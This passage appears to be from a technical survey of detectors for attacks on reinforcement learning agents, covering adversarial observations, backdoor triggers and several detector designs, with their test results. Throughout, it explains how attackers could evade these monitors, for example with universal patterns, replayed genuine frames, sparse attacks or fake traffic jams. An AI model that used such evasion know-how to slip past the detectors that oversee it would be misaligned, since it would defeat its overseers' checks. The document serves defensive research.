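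But a shared direction doesn't guarantee an unusual score. A universal pattern has to work on many states, so on some of them it may push the observation well past the decision boundary, into a region where the policy responds normally. The six attacks in the Atari tests all used the current state, so they don't show whether the detector would catch a universal pattern. A simple test would be to calibrate the detector as before, add a universal pattern to the frames, and count the alarms.

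Attackers may not need an elaborate search to find harmful directions. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, reports that these directions are more common than worst-case attacks suggest, and that an attacker without access to the network can find them by more natural means. The proposition does not cover changes found this way either.

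An attacker can also replace the current frame with a genuine one from another moment without searching around the current state. Tekgul and Marchal leave this attack out of their threat model because they consider it easy to detect. But the second-order test scores each observation separately, so a genuine frame gets the same score whenever the agent receives it. If the car near the wall receives an unaltered image recorded on an open road, L will be normal. Detecting the switch requires comparing the image with what the car observed and did just before.

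### Hidden triggers

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) addresses a different threat, the backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the agent itself. The agent behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels or a particular series of moves by an opponent, and then starts taking actions that make it fail. The trigger can be an arbitrary pattern, so the attacker doesn't have to search for an alteration near the current state. An opponent's moves can activate the backdoor even when every observation is genuine.

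PolicyGuard calibrates on recordings of the agent in a clean environment, where the trigger never appears, so the calibration data contains none of the hidden misbehaviour. It needs only the agent's observations and actions, whereas the second-order test needs access to the policy's gradients.

From 20,000 recorded episodes of up to 200 steps, PolicyGuard trains a recurrent network to summarise what has happened so far, and a Gaussian process to predict the final reward from these summaries. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction. The variance is small near the training data and grows with distance from it. With a single noise-free training point at distance d, for example, it would be

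1 − exp(−d²/γ²),

where γ sets how quickly similarity fades. This equals 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of γ and 0.98 at 2γ. PolicyGuard uses the variance as its score, so it raises an alarm when the agent's recent observations and actions are unlike those in the recordings.

The model takes complete episodes as input, but detection has to happen before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the history so far to the later parts of many recorded episodes, computes the variance at the current step for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results. PolicyGuard performed best with more than 64 combinations.

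Guo and Huang also offer a proof that triggered steps have a higher expected variance than normal ones. It assumes that the summaries of triggered steps lie further from the model's reference points, which is most of what a designer would want to establish. Even with this assumption, the proof has a gap, because being further from every reference point doesn't always increase the variance. For example, if two reference points have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, an input with a similarity of 0.9 to both has a variance of about 0.147. An input further from both, with similarities of 0.85 and 0.6, has a lower variance of about 0.134. The case for PolicyGuard therefore depends mainly on its tests.

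Guo and Huang tested it on three Atari games with pixel triggers and four simulated contests with triggers in an opponent's behaviour. They scored only the first four steps after each trigger, when an alarm could still come early enough to help. The agents usually failed only after at least seven bad steps in a row in Atari and ten in the contests. The table gives the average AUROC. "Trained" means the agent learned the hidden behaviour, and "hard-coded" means the attacker added a separate failing policy and a rule for switching to it.

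| Detector | Pixels, trained | Opponent, trained | Pixels, hard-coded | Opponent, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| SHINE, which needs the whole episode | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| STRIP, which needs action probabilities | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |

STRIP outperformed PolicyGuard on trained pixel triggers but did no better than chance on hard-coded ones. PolicyGuard performed similarly on both, probably because it measures what the agent does, regardless of how the attacker built the backdoor. But its false alarm rate was much higher than the 1% in the curvature tests. Against a newer backdoor attack called Q-Inception, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of normal steps.

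Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about PolicyGuard. In two of the contests, the backdoor worked only when the attacker tampered with more than 40% of the training data, and then the agent played worse without the trigger and the variance rose well above normal. In Breakout, PolicyGuard still reached an AUROC of 0.837 against a trigger designed to keep the variance low, after the defender had retrained the Gaussian process on the new agent.

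All these tests used tampered agents, so they don't show how well PolicyGuard would detect false observations sent to an untampered agent. It might work if the observations, or the agent's responses to them, were unlike anything in the recordings. PolicyGuard also needs a clean environment that matches the one in which the agent will operate. Guo and Huang acknowledge that such a match may not be possible in practice, and that they have not tested the method on physical systems with noisy sensors and changing conditions.

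## Can a model of the environment reveal an unknown attack?

A model of the environment can reveal an attack if the false observation doesn't follow from what the agent observed and did just before. It could catch the genuine open-road image that the curvature test misses. Detectors of this kind have caught attacks without training on samples of them, but the best-known one failed in Pong against some attacks that reuse a fixed pattern.

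### Predicting the next observation

The designer records normal operation and trains a model G to predict each observation from the m observations and actions before it:

ôₜ = G(oₜ₋ₘ, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋ₘ, …, aₜ₋₁).

The detector's score measures the difference between the prediction ôₜ and the received observation oₜ. A large difference means that p(oₜ | oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) is small. These probabilities form the denominator of the likelihood ratio for an attacked episode, which is the part that can be estimated from normal data.

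A false observation can look ordinary and still give a large score. *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a grid of nine cells. The agent moves up from the bottom row to the middle row, but the attacker reports that it has reached the top row. The agent often visits the top row, so a detector that checks observations one at a time finds nothing unusual. Checking transitions reveals the attack, because no action moves the agent two cells.

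The model predicts each reading from earlier ones, so a false reading makes the next prediction wrong too. Suppose a car is 5 metres from a wall and approaches it at 2 metres a second, and a sensor reports the distance every half second. The model predicts that the next reading will be 4 metres. An attacker adds 2 metres, so the reading is 6 and the mismatch is 2. Half a second later, the true distance is 3 metres and the attacker reports 5. The model also predicts 5, because it starts from the false reading of 6, so the mismatch disappears until the attack stops.

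The detector could avoid this by replacing the first false reading with its own prediction of 4 metres. It would then predict 3 metres at the next step, and the mismatch would remain at 2 metres. But this works only if the detector catches the first false reading. The model's errors also build up while the detector relies on its own predictions.

### Visual Foresight

Visual Foresight, which Lin and colleagues designed for Atari agents, predicts the current frame but does not compare it with the received frame pixel by pixel. The attacks in their tests changed each pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image. The prediction model's own errors could easily be larger. The detector therefore runs the policy on both frames and compares the action probabilities:

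score = Σₐ |π(a | x̂ₜ) − π(a | xₜ)|,

where x̂ₜ is the predicted frame and xₜ the received one. If the policy would move up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1 on the predicted frame, but 0.2 and 0.8 on the received one, the score is 1.4 out of a possible 2. When the score exceeds a threshold, the agent chooses its action from the predicted frame.

Lin and colleagues trained a prediction network for each of five games: Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. Each network was trained on a million frames of unattacked play in which the agent took a random action 30% of the time. The random actions probably helped, because they took the agent to situations it would rarely reach by playing well but might reach under attack.

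In the tests, an attacker who knew the policy but not the detector altered half of all frames, using FGSM, the basic iterative method or the Carlini-Wagner attack. Visual Foresight compared favourably with three detectors that examine one frame at a time: feature squeezing, an autoencoder and a measure of the policy's uncertainty. Lin and colleagues report the results as curves and give no table of detection rates. They counted an altered frame as an attack only if it changed the agent's action. This definition favours a detector that measures changes in the action probabilities, though an attack that leaves the action unchanged does no immediate harm.

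The score continued to indicate an attack for up to 200 consecutive altered frames in the three games where it was plotted over time. Agents that acted on the predicted frames also kept performing well when an attacker altered a large share of the frames, but agents that took a random action after each alarm did not.

This method depends on accurate prediction. In Pong, prediction networks with smaller errors detected attacks better. Lin and colleagues expect the method to suit games and robots in controlled indoor settings, but think it would be difficult to extend to places where appearances vary and the near future is uncertain.

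### The retest with universal perturbations

Tekgul and Marchal retested Visual Foresight in Pong and Freeway with an L∞ limit of 0.01. Besides FGSM, they used four attacks that apply precomputed patterns. UAP-S uses a separate pattern for each of the four frames the agent receives at a time, while UAP-O uses one pattern for all four. OSFW computes its patterns from the first frames of each episode, and OSFW(U) computes them once from a recorded episode. The table gives the average return over ten episodes.

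| Attack | Pong, no defence | Pong, Visual Foresight | Freeway, no defence | Freeway, Visual Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 |
| FGSM | −21.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| OSFW | −20.0 | −19.7 | 2.0 | 24.1 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

Visual Foresight completely restored the agent's play in Pong under FGSM. Under UAP-S and UAP-O the agent only matched its opponent, and under OSFW(U) it lost every point. The defence did better in Freeway, though OSFW(U) reduced the return to 4.4 at a limit of 0.02 and to zero at 0.05.

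Tekgul and Marchal point out that detection depends on how accurate the predictions are and on the threshold. Another possible cause is that the patterns also alter the earlier frames. Tekgul and Marchal's version of Visual Foresight predicts the fourth frame of each input from the previous three. FGSM computes new noise for each complete input, so it has to change frames already in the agent's memory. UAP-S and UAP-O alter each frame as it arrives, and the altered frame stays in memory. The prediction network may therefore copy the pattern into its prediction, just as the car's model carried the false 2 metres forward.

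Even a perfect prediction of the fourth frame might not help if the other three frames still carry the attacker's pattern. The policy may then respond almost as badly to the partly predicted input as to the received one, which would make the score low and any replacement action poor.

Lin and colleagues argued that altered earlier frames would do little harm, because the attacker designs them to fool the policy and not the prediction network. They also argued that an attacker who wanted to fool the network would have to start several frames early, which would make the attack easier to detect. But a universal attack already alters every frame, so starting early requires no extra work from the attacker.

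The cause is unclear because the retest reports returns without detection rates. The detector may have missed the attacks, or it may have raised alarms and then supplied bad actions. Tekgul and Marchal also wrote their own version of the software, which may differ from the original. The larger alterations can't be the whole explanation, because Visual Foresight restored a return of 21 under FGSM even at a limit of 0.05. Under UAP-S, the return in Pong rose from 0.7 to 9.4 when the limit doubled to 0.02. Repeating the test with unaltered frames in the detector's memory would show how much the frame history affects the result.

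### Detecting and denoising

In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) use two networks to protect simulated robots without changing the robots' policies. The detector checks for false observations, and the denoiser estimates the true observation after an alarm.

Both networks are variational autoencoders with recurrent layers, which let them use earlier observations. An encoder turns the observations so far into a normal distribution q, the network draws a list of numbers zₜ from it, and a decoder rebuilds the observation from zₜ. Training the detector maximises

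E[log p(oₜ | zₜ, hₜ)] − D_KL(q(zₜ | oₜ, hₜ) ‖ prior),

where hₜ here stands for the network's memory of earlier steps. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps q close to a reference distribution, the prior, which limits how much detail zₜ can carry. The detector raises an alarm when any value in the rebuilt observation differs from the received value by more than a threshold.

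This is a looser model of the environment than Visual Foresight's. The network doesn't receive the agent's actions, so it learns which sequences of observations are normal without learning what each action does. It also receives the observation it is meant to check, so it might accurately reproduce a false observation that looks enough like a normal one.

The denoiser has the same design but learns to turn altered observations into true ones, so its training requires attack samples. Xiong and colleagues made these samples by altering recorded observations without letting a robot act on them, so that no robot would fall over during training. They used the opposite attack, which changes the policy's action as much as possible, and the Q-function attack, which leads the policy to an action with a low estimated return. The data therefore don't include the unusual states that a robot reaches after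 acting on altered observations.

The detector's network learned only from normal observations, but Xiong and colleagues tuned the detector's threshold to miss almost no attacks, so the detector as a whole was trained using attacks.

They tested the defence on the same two attacks, a learned attacker, and an attack that plans a harmful series of actions. The detectors missed fewer than 4% of altered observations. Without an attack, at least 95% of their decisions were correct, which still allows up to about 50 false alarms in an episode of 1,000 steps. The false alarms did little harm, and the robots kept 91% to 100% of their usual reward.

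The table compares the defence with ATLA, which trains an agent against a learned attacker. Each value is the average reward under the most damaging of the four attacks. PPO and TD3 are the algorithms used to train the protected policies.

| Robot | ATLA | Detection and denoising, PPO | Detection and denoising, TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,761 | 2,615 | 2,219 |
| Walker2d | 1,430 | 1,393 | 4,005 |
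| HalfCheetah | 4,617 | 3,765 | 8,174 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 1,042 | 2,137 |
| Humanoid | 2,719 | 1,695 | 4,042 |

Detection and denoising beat ATLA in five of the ten comparisons, four of which involved TD3 policies. The TD3 policies also scored higher than the ATLA agents when there was no attack, so the defence may not explain the whole difference. On Ant, both protected policies did worst under the Q-function attack, even though the denoiser had been trained on it.

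Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about both networks. The largest fall in reward was 28%, but in some tests the reward rose, by as much as 63%. They attribute this to randomness in the networks and the difficulty of fooling the detector and the policy together. An attack that improves the agent's performance is a weak test of a defence, however, and a formula in their appendix suggests another reason for the weakness. It has the attacker maximise

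‖det(ô) − o‖∞,

where o is the true observation, ô the false one and det(ô) the detector's reconstruction of ô. The false observation lies within ε of the true one, so the detector's score, ‖det(ô) − ô‖∞, is at least this distance minus ε. An attacker who makes the distance large enough therefore guarantees an alarm. The main text describes the opposite aim, a smaller score, so the formula may be a slip. If the attackers really used it, the tests reveal little about an attacker who tries to keep the score low.

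### Clustering transitions

A detector can also check transitions without predicting anything. Majadas and colleagues record transitions (s, a, s′, r) from about 200 unattacked episodes, where s′ is the next state and r the reward. The k-means algorithm sorts the transitions into k groups and represents each group by its average, or centroid. The detector raises an alarm if a new transition is further from its nearest centroid than the average distance for that group.

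The experiments tested the method on a small grid world and three standard control problems, using 1,024 groups. The attacks added noise to the agent's state. The uniform attack did this at every step, the timed attack did it only when the agent strongly preferred one action, and the multi-objective attack was trained to cause damage with little interference. The table gives the published accuracy for detecting each attack.

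| Task | Multi-objective, high damage | Uniform | Timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Cart-pole | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Mountain car | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Acrobot | 0.88 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

These figures come without false positive rates, which could be high. Some normal transitions in a group are almost certain to be further from the centroid than average. If the points were spread evenly over a flat disc, 56% would be further than average. The problem is largely absent in the grid world, because it has so few possible transitions that 1,024 groups can represent each one exactly. For the other tasks, a designer could choose a larger distance that gives an acceptable false positive rate on normal data, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

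Majadas and colleagues attribute the weak results on mountain car to the task having only two state variables and to small differences between attacked and normal transitions. The distance measure may also contribute. Position ranges over 1.8 units and velocity over only 0.14, but the distance formula gives both the same weight. Noise of 0.025 therefore adds the same amount to the distance in either variable, even though it is 18% of the velocity range and only 1.4% of the position range. Rescaling the variables might make false velocities easier to detect.

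The method also raises false alarms on true observations after an attack has moved the agent to a rarely visited state. Majadas and colleagues suggest more exploration when recording normal data, much as Lin and colleagues used random actions. This would reduce false alarms but also make more unusual transitions count as normal.

### Models that predict their own uncertainty

How unusual a prediction error is depends on the situation. A probabilistic dynamics model therefore predicts both a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the next observation o, and the detector can use the standardised error |o − μ|/σ as its score. Suppose a reading places a car half a metre further from a wall than predicted. This error is five standard deviations on a dry road, where σ might be 0.1 metres, but only one on ice, where σ might be 0.5 metres. Scaling by σ reduces false alarms on ice, but it also lets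 an attacker make larger changes there without being detected.

Designers often train several models of the environment on the same data. Their predictions tend to agree in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones. A detector that treats disagreement as extra uncertainty becomes less sensitive in unfamiliar states, which an attacker may have led the agent into. A detector that treats disagreement as a reason for an alarm may keep raising alarms after the observations are true again.

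Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) used probabilistic dynamics models to detect conditions outside an agent's training. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, both cite their work. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) monitored the prediction errors of an autoregressive recurrent network, which can use its own earlier predictions as inputs. A detector that used only those predictions as inputs would keep false observations out of its history, but its errors would grow with every step.

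Newer work aims for faster detection (*DEEDEE*, 2025) or for guarantees (*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, 2025). *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how well a forward-time model and a backward-time model explain each transition. For example, a braking car slows down, but the reversed sequence would show it speeding up with its brakes on. The method covers corrupted observations, faulty actions and changed dynamics. According to the paper, the errors of learned models usually grow late in an episode, especially near its end or when objects touch, so a detector may raise an alarm then even if an anomaly has had no effect.

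A detector that catches a faulty sensor or a heavier robot may still miss an attack, because an attacker can search for the change that harms the agent most while causing little mismatch with the model's predictions.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis can provide a simple model of the environment. The designer finds the few directions V along which normal data vary most and scores a new case x by what those directions leave unexplained:

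score = ‖(x − μ) − VVᵀ(x − μ)‖²,

where μ is the average of the normal data. Suppose that x contains the car's previous distance from the wall, its speed and its present distance. In normal operation, the present distance is roughly the previous distance minus the speed times the time step, so the data lie close to a flat plane. The score then measures how far a reading departs from this rule. The analysis finds the rule without anyone writing it down, but it can find only rules that are approximately linear.

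The path-planning detector that Wu and colleagues describe uses principal components. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues tested eleven detectors on a simulated motorway, including one that also uses principal components. The detectors examine the activity inside the policy network at a single step, so they model the policy's normal responses rather than the environment. Trained on 500 normal samples, the principal-component detector achieved an AUROC of 1.00 in separating normal driving from three attacks, which made the car brake, accelerate or keep changing lanes.

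These attacks were large, since the inputs ranged from 0 to 1 and the L₂ limit of 3 was enough to change nine of them across their full range. Pintor and colleagues also showed that stopping the car after an alarm reduced crashes. They used a one-class support vector machine with a false positive rate of 10% per step, and an episode lasted up to 40 steps. If false alarms were independent, 99% of full-length unattacked episodes would contain at least one, so the car would almost always stop early even without an attack.

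### What the agent can't observe

Visual Foresight and similar detectors need the available history to make the next observation predictable. A single Pong frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, but several frames do, and a model that receives them can predict the next one. Pintor and colleagues criticise these detectors for requiring an environment that the agent can observe completely, but that condition is stricter than necessary.

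The history is often not enough to predict the next image. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the model cannot predict it, so the genuine image produces a large mismatch. A designer can raise the threshold to avoid false alarms in such cases, but an attacker could then insert a false pedestrian without triggering an alarm. Removing the real pedestrian from every image is even easier to hide, because the model predicts an empty road.

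## Can the agent's actions and rewards reveal an unknown attack?

An observation attack does harm only by changing the agent's actions, and the harm usually lowers the agent's reward. A detector can therefore monitor actions or rewards without judging whether an observation is genuine. This has worked in long games and in simulated teams, but it can detect an attack only after the agent has acted on false observations. It may also miss an attacker who changes only a few actions.

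### The order of actions

Tekgul and Marchal observed that an Atari agent's actions come in a similar order in every episode, and that attacks disrupt this pattern. Their Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³) uses only the agent's actions.

1. Run the agent for 12 clean episodes and count how often each action follows each other action. The counts give p(b | a), the probability that action b comes straight after action a.
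2. Run another 24 clean episodes. In each one, build a similar table q(b | a) from the actions so far and, after an initial wait, measure at every step how far q is from p.
3. Set the threshold at a high percentile of these measurements, or at the highest of them.
4. During operation, update q after every action and raise an alarm if the distance stays above the threshold for most of a window of steps.

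The paper's wording of the last condition is unclear, but the published settings suggest that between 60% and 100% of the steps in the window must exceed the threshold. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which one can compute as

D = Σₐ w(a) Σ_b q(b | a) ln[q(b | a)/p(b | a)],

where w(a) is the share of steps in the present episode on which the agent took action a.

Suppose an agent can only move up or down, and in clean episodes it repeats its last action 90% of the time, whichever action that was. In an ordinary new episode it might repeat 88% of the time, so the divergence is 0.88 ln(0.88/0.9) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.1), or about 0.002. Under an attack that makes the agent switch direction more often, it might repeat only 60% of the time, so the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. A threshold of 0.02 would easily separate the two episodes.

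The table q covers the whole episode, so clean steps dilute the effect of an attack that starts late. If the agent in this example plays 400 clean steps before the attack begins, the divergence passes 0.02 after about 110 attacked steps. After 2,000 clean steps, it takes about 550 attacked steps.

### Results in three games

Tekgul and Marchal tested AD³ in Pong, Freeway and Breakout on agents trained with DQN, A2C and PPO. They used the same five attacks as in their retest of Visual Foresight, all with an L∞ limit of 0.01. AD³ had perfect precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and perfect recall (the true positive rate, here measured per episode) in all 15 combinations of agent and attack in Pong, and in 12 of 15 in Freeway. The table lists weaker results from Freeway and Breakout.

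| Game and agent | Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | FGSM | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Freeway, PPO | OSFW | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Freeway, PPO | OSFW(U) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Breakout, DQN | FGSM, OSFW, UAP-S, UAP-O | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, DQN | OSFW(U) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Breakout, A2C | UAP-S | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Breakout, PPO | OSFW, UAP-S, UAP-O | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The tests used only ten episodes each, and ten episodes without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence). If the Breakout tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked episodes, a precision of 0.7 with full recall means that the detector raised an alarm in about four in ten clean episodes. In slides from 2022, Tekgul and Marchal call the detector "not effective in Breakout" because of the false alarms for the DQN and PPO agents.

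The missed attacks in Freeway were weak. In some episodes they changed only 20% to 30% of the agent's actions, and the agent still scored well.

Breakout causes a different problem because an attacked agent soon loses the game. Some attacked episodes lasted only 112 steps, too few for a reliable table of action pairs. Even if a clean episode followed the learned table exactly, chance would produce an average divergence of about k(k − 1)/(2N) after N steps with k actions. For the four actions in Breakout, this is 0.10 after 60 steps and 0.015 after 400. In Pong, AD³ therefore waits 400 steps before it starts comparing and then uses a window of 200. An Atari agent acts 15 times a second, so an alarm takes about 40 seconds. In Freeway the wait is 200 or 400 steps, depending on the agent. In Breakout the detector has to start after 60 steps, when chance differences are still large. Most of the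 clean measurements used to set the threshold come from later steps, when these differences are smaller, so an unattacked episode can easily exceed the threshold at the start.

A 40-second delay is acceptable in Pong, where a game is long and the agent can withdraw before losing it, but not for a car near a wall. Tekgul and Marchal counted a game as lost only if the opponent reached 21 points before any alarm. By this measure, agents with AD³ lost no games under any of the five attacks, even at a limit of 0.02. Agents with Visual Foresight lost every game under OSFW and OSFW(U). The AD³ result is meaningful only because AD³ raised no false alarms in Pong, since an agent whose detector raised an alarm in every episode would also lose no games.

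### How attacks shaped the settings

AD³ learns its table and sets its threshold from clean episodes, but it also needs values for the length of the wait, the length of the window, the percentile and the share of the window that must exceed the threshold. Tekgul and Marchal chose these by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the one with the highest F1 score. F1 is an average of precision and recall, and computing it requires attacked episodes. The published scores are for these settings against the same five attacks, so they don't measure how AD³ would perform with settings chosen from clean data alone.

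The settings also vary widely between games and agents, with the percentile ranging from 90 to 100 and the wait from 60 to 400 steps. A designer who had seen only clean games of Breakout would have had little reason to choose a wait of 60, because the attack is what shortens the episodes.

Tekgul and Marchal designed AD³ for attacks that continue throughout an episode. An attacker who knows about the detector could attack less often, or alter only the few observations needed to lure the agent into a particular state. The timed attack of Lin and colleagues did full damage while altering about a quarter of the frames, so attacking less often doesn't always weaken the attack, as Tekgul and Marchal argue it does. In the two-action example, an attack on a quarter of the steps would give a divergence of about 0.026, barely above the threshold, and an attack on a tenth would give 0.005.

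### Teammates as observers

AD³ does not account for the situation in which the agent acts, so a car that brakes and accelerates in its usual pattern but at the wrong moments produces a normal table. In a team, each agent can compare a teammate's action with its own observations, which remain genuine when an attacker falsifies only the teammate's. Teammates can also notice when an attacker replaces an agent's actions directly, a kind of attack that Wu and colleagues say can often bypass defences based on perception.

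Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built such a detector for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. Each agent has one recurrent network per teammate. The network learns from 20,000 clean episodes to predict the teammate's next action from the observing agent's own observations. If it gives probability p(a) to each action a, the score for the action aₜ that the teammate actually takes is

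zₜ = ln[p(aₜ) / maxₐ p(a)].

Suppose the network assigns three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first action scores 0 and the third scores ln(0.1/0.7), or about −1.9. If the network assigns all actions the same probability, every action scores 0, so a teammate isn't penalised when the network can't predict what it will do. The detector averages the scores over time and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

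The tests used two battles from the computer game StarCraft II, a game where three agents chase a prey, and a game where five agents collect food on a grid. One attacker controlled the victim's actions and had learned to minimise the team's reward. The AUROC for detecting this attacker, computed over whole episodes, was between 0.979 and 1. For an attacker that altered the victim's observations, the AUROC was 0.873 in the food game and between 0.96 and 0.999 in the other three tasks. In the larger StarCraft battle, which could last 150 steps, both attacks triggered alarms in under 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms.

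The food game also exposed the method's main weakness. An attacker trained to avoid detection did as much damage there as the strongest attacker, but the detector caught it in only about 20% of episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents' observations have too little in common for one agent to predict another, or because the task requires such exact cooperation that a small change in one agent's behaviour ruins it.

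### Continuous actions

Robots usually choose actions from a continuous range, such as the force on each joint. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore have each network predict a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The score becomes

zₜ = −½(aₜ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(aₜ − μ).

If the prediction is correct, this score has mean −d/2 and variance d/2 in every situation, where d is the number of values in an action. For a robot with four joints, the mean is −2 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so a score of −9 is about five standard deviations below the mean. In the four tasks tested, the average score in clean episodes was close to −d/2, for instance −2.01 when −d/2 was −2.

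A cumulative test then adds up the deviations from the mean over time. It detects deviations in both directions, so it also raises an alarm if a teammate follows the prediction too closely, as an attacker who always chose the most probable action might.

The tasks were Multiwalker, in which five robots carry a package; Tag, another chase; World Comm, a larger chase with hiding places; and Pistonball, in which ten pistons push a ball. The random attacker chose actions at random, and the gradient attacker changed the victim's action slightly in the most harmful direction. Two adaptive attackers saw the detector's scores during training and received a penalty when those scores moved away from the mean. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the team's average reward in brackets.

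| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – (−12.7) | – (101.8) | – (37.6) | – (228.6) |
| Learned, to minimise reward | 0.996 (−107.6) | 0.993 (64.9) | 0.995 (26.7) | 0.999 (83.1) |
| Random | 0.995 (−75.6) | 0.843 (68.1) | 0.677 (30.4) | 0.997 (202.1) |
| Gradient | 0.674 (−42.7) | 0.653 (90.4) | 0.884 (34.7) | 0.581 (215.1) |
| Adaptive, first | 0.929 (−96.9) | 0.988 (65.1) | 0.992 (27.8) | 0.907 (95.5) |
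| Adaptive, second | 0.954 (−89.6) | 0.968 (69.2) | 0.912 (30.1) | 0.876 (139.3) |

The table gives weaker support than Kazari and colleagues suggest for their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can remain undetected. In World Comm, the random attack lowered the reward by 19%, yet the AUROC was only 0.677. The second adaptive attack did almost the same damage there but was much easier to detect. The adaptive attackers may also not have been very good at hiding. In Multiwalker, the second adaptive attacker received twice the penalty for unusual scores, yet it was slightly easier to detect than the first.

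Most of the information came from the actions. Kazari and colleagues also tried a detector with which each agent checked only its own observations for signs of a problem in the team. Against the most damaging attack, its AUROC was 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag. The relationships between the numbers in an action also matter. When the networks treated these numbers as independent, the AUROC against the random attack fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag.

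They also adapted the 2023 detector to these tasks by dividing each number's range into intervals. It did worse against the most damaging attack, with an AUROC of 0.758 in Pistonball, but better against the gradient attack in Tag, at 0.858. A slight change can push an action into the next interval, which the older detector treats as a different action. But with three intervals for each of the nine numbers in a World Comm action, a network needs almost 20,000 outputs, compared with 54 for the newer method.

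The detector flagged damaging attacks in fewer than five steps on average at a low false positive rate, but this average excludes the attacked episodes that the detector missed. Its performance also depends heavily on a sensitivity setting. In Multiwalker, changing this setting from 0.5 to 1 lowered the AUROC against the random attack from 0.99 to 0.55. Choosing the setting by comparing such figures would again require attacked episodes.

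The method assumes that the observing agents can see or infer their teammates' actions and that their own observations are genuine. If an attacker altered an observer's observations instead, the observer's predictions would be wrong and it might flag a teammate that was not under attack. In these tests, an alarm from any one agent counted as a detection. Requiring two agents to agree would reduce false alarms but miss an attack that only one agent could see.

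### Unexpectedly poor rewards

An agent that works alone can compare the reward it receives with the reward it expected. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, use the advantage, which in its simplest form is

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the return the agent expects from state s. Suppose that a car expects a return of 10 both before and after a step, that γ is 0.9, and that the usual reward is 1. The advantage is then 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. If the car scrapes a wall that it believed to be three metres away and receives −5, the advantage is −6.

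Havens and colleagues' Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy gives the agent one policy for normal operation and another for use under attack. A master policy receives only the recent advantage of each and chooses which one acts, so choosing the second serves as an alarm. The master learns during operation from the rewards that follow its choices, without being given labels for when an attack is under way. The method therefore needs no attack samples beforehand, but the agent must be attacked before the master can learn to detect attacks. Havens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent must first receive an unexpected reward, and that the master may need long periods of attack to learn which advantages are suspicious.

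There is little evidence on how well the master detects attacks. The main numerical comparison replaced it with an oracle that always knew whether an attack was under way. When attacks came in long phases, the oracle agent's normal policy later reached 99% of its usual attack-free return, compared with 47% for an agent that had learned a single policy throughout. This shows the benefit of knowing when an attack is happening. In a graph from one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the learned master mostly chose one policy during attacks and the other between them. The attacks were random noise or a random shift in one direction, not tailored to the policy.

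Havens and colleagues argue that evading this detector would be hard or infeasible, because the attacker would have to keep showing the agent states in which it expects a reward as poor as the one it receives. This looks easy for some goals, such as delaying a car. The attacker can show the agent driving the car a false traffic jam. The agent then drives slowly and receives little reward, but it expected little in a traffic jam, so the advantage stays near zero.

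The method also assumes that the attacker can't alter the reward. Havens and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of an attack, and Tekgul and Marchal likewise assume in their slides that a realistic attacker can't change the rewards the agent receives. But *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) lists reward attacks among the common types, and an attacker may not need separate access to the reward. If the car computes its reward from the measured distance to the wall, a false distance produces a false reward that is consistent with it.

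Rewards must also arrive early enough to reveal an attack before it does harm. In Pong, the agent receives no reward until someone wins a point, and a car penalized only for collisions receives no penalty until it crashes. Many agents receive no reward at all after training, because the designer computed it in a simulator.

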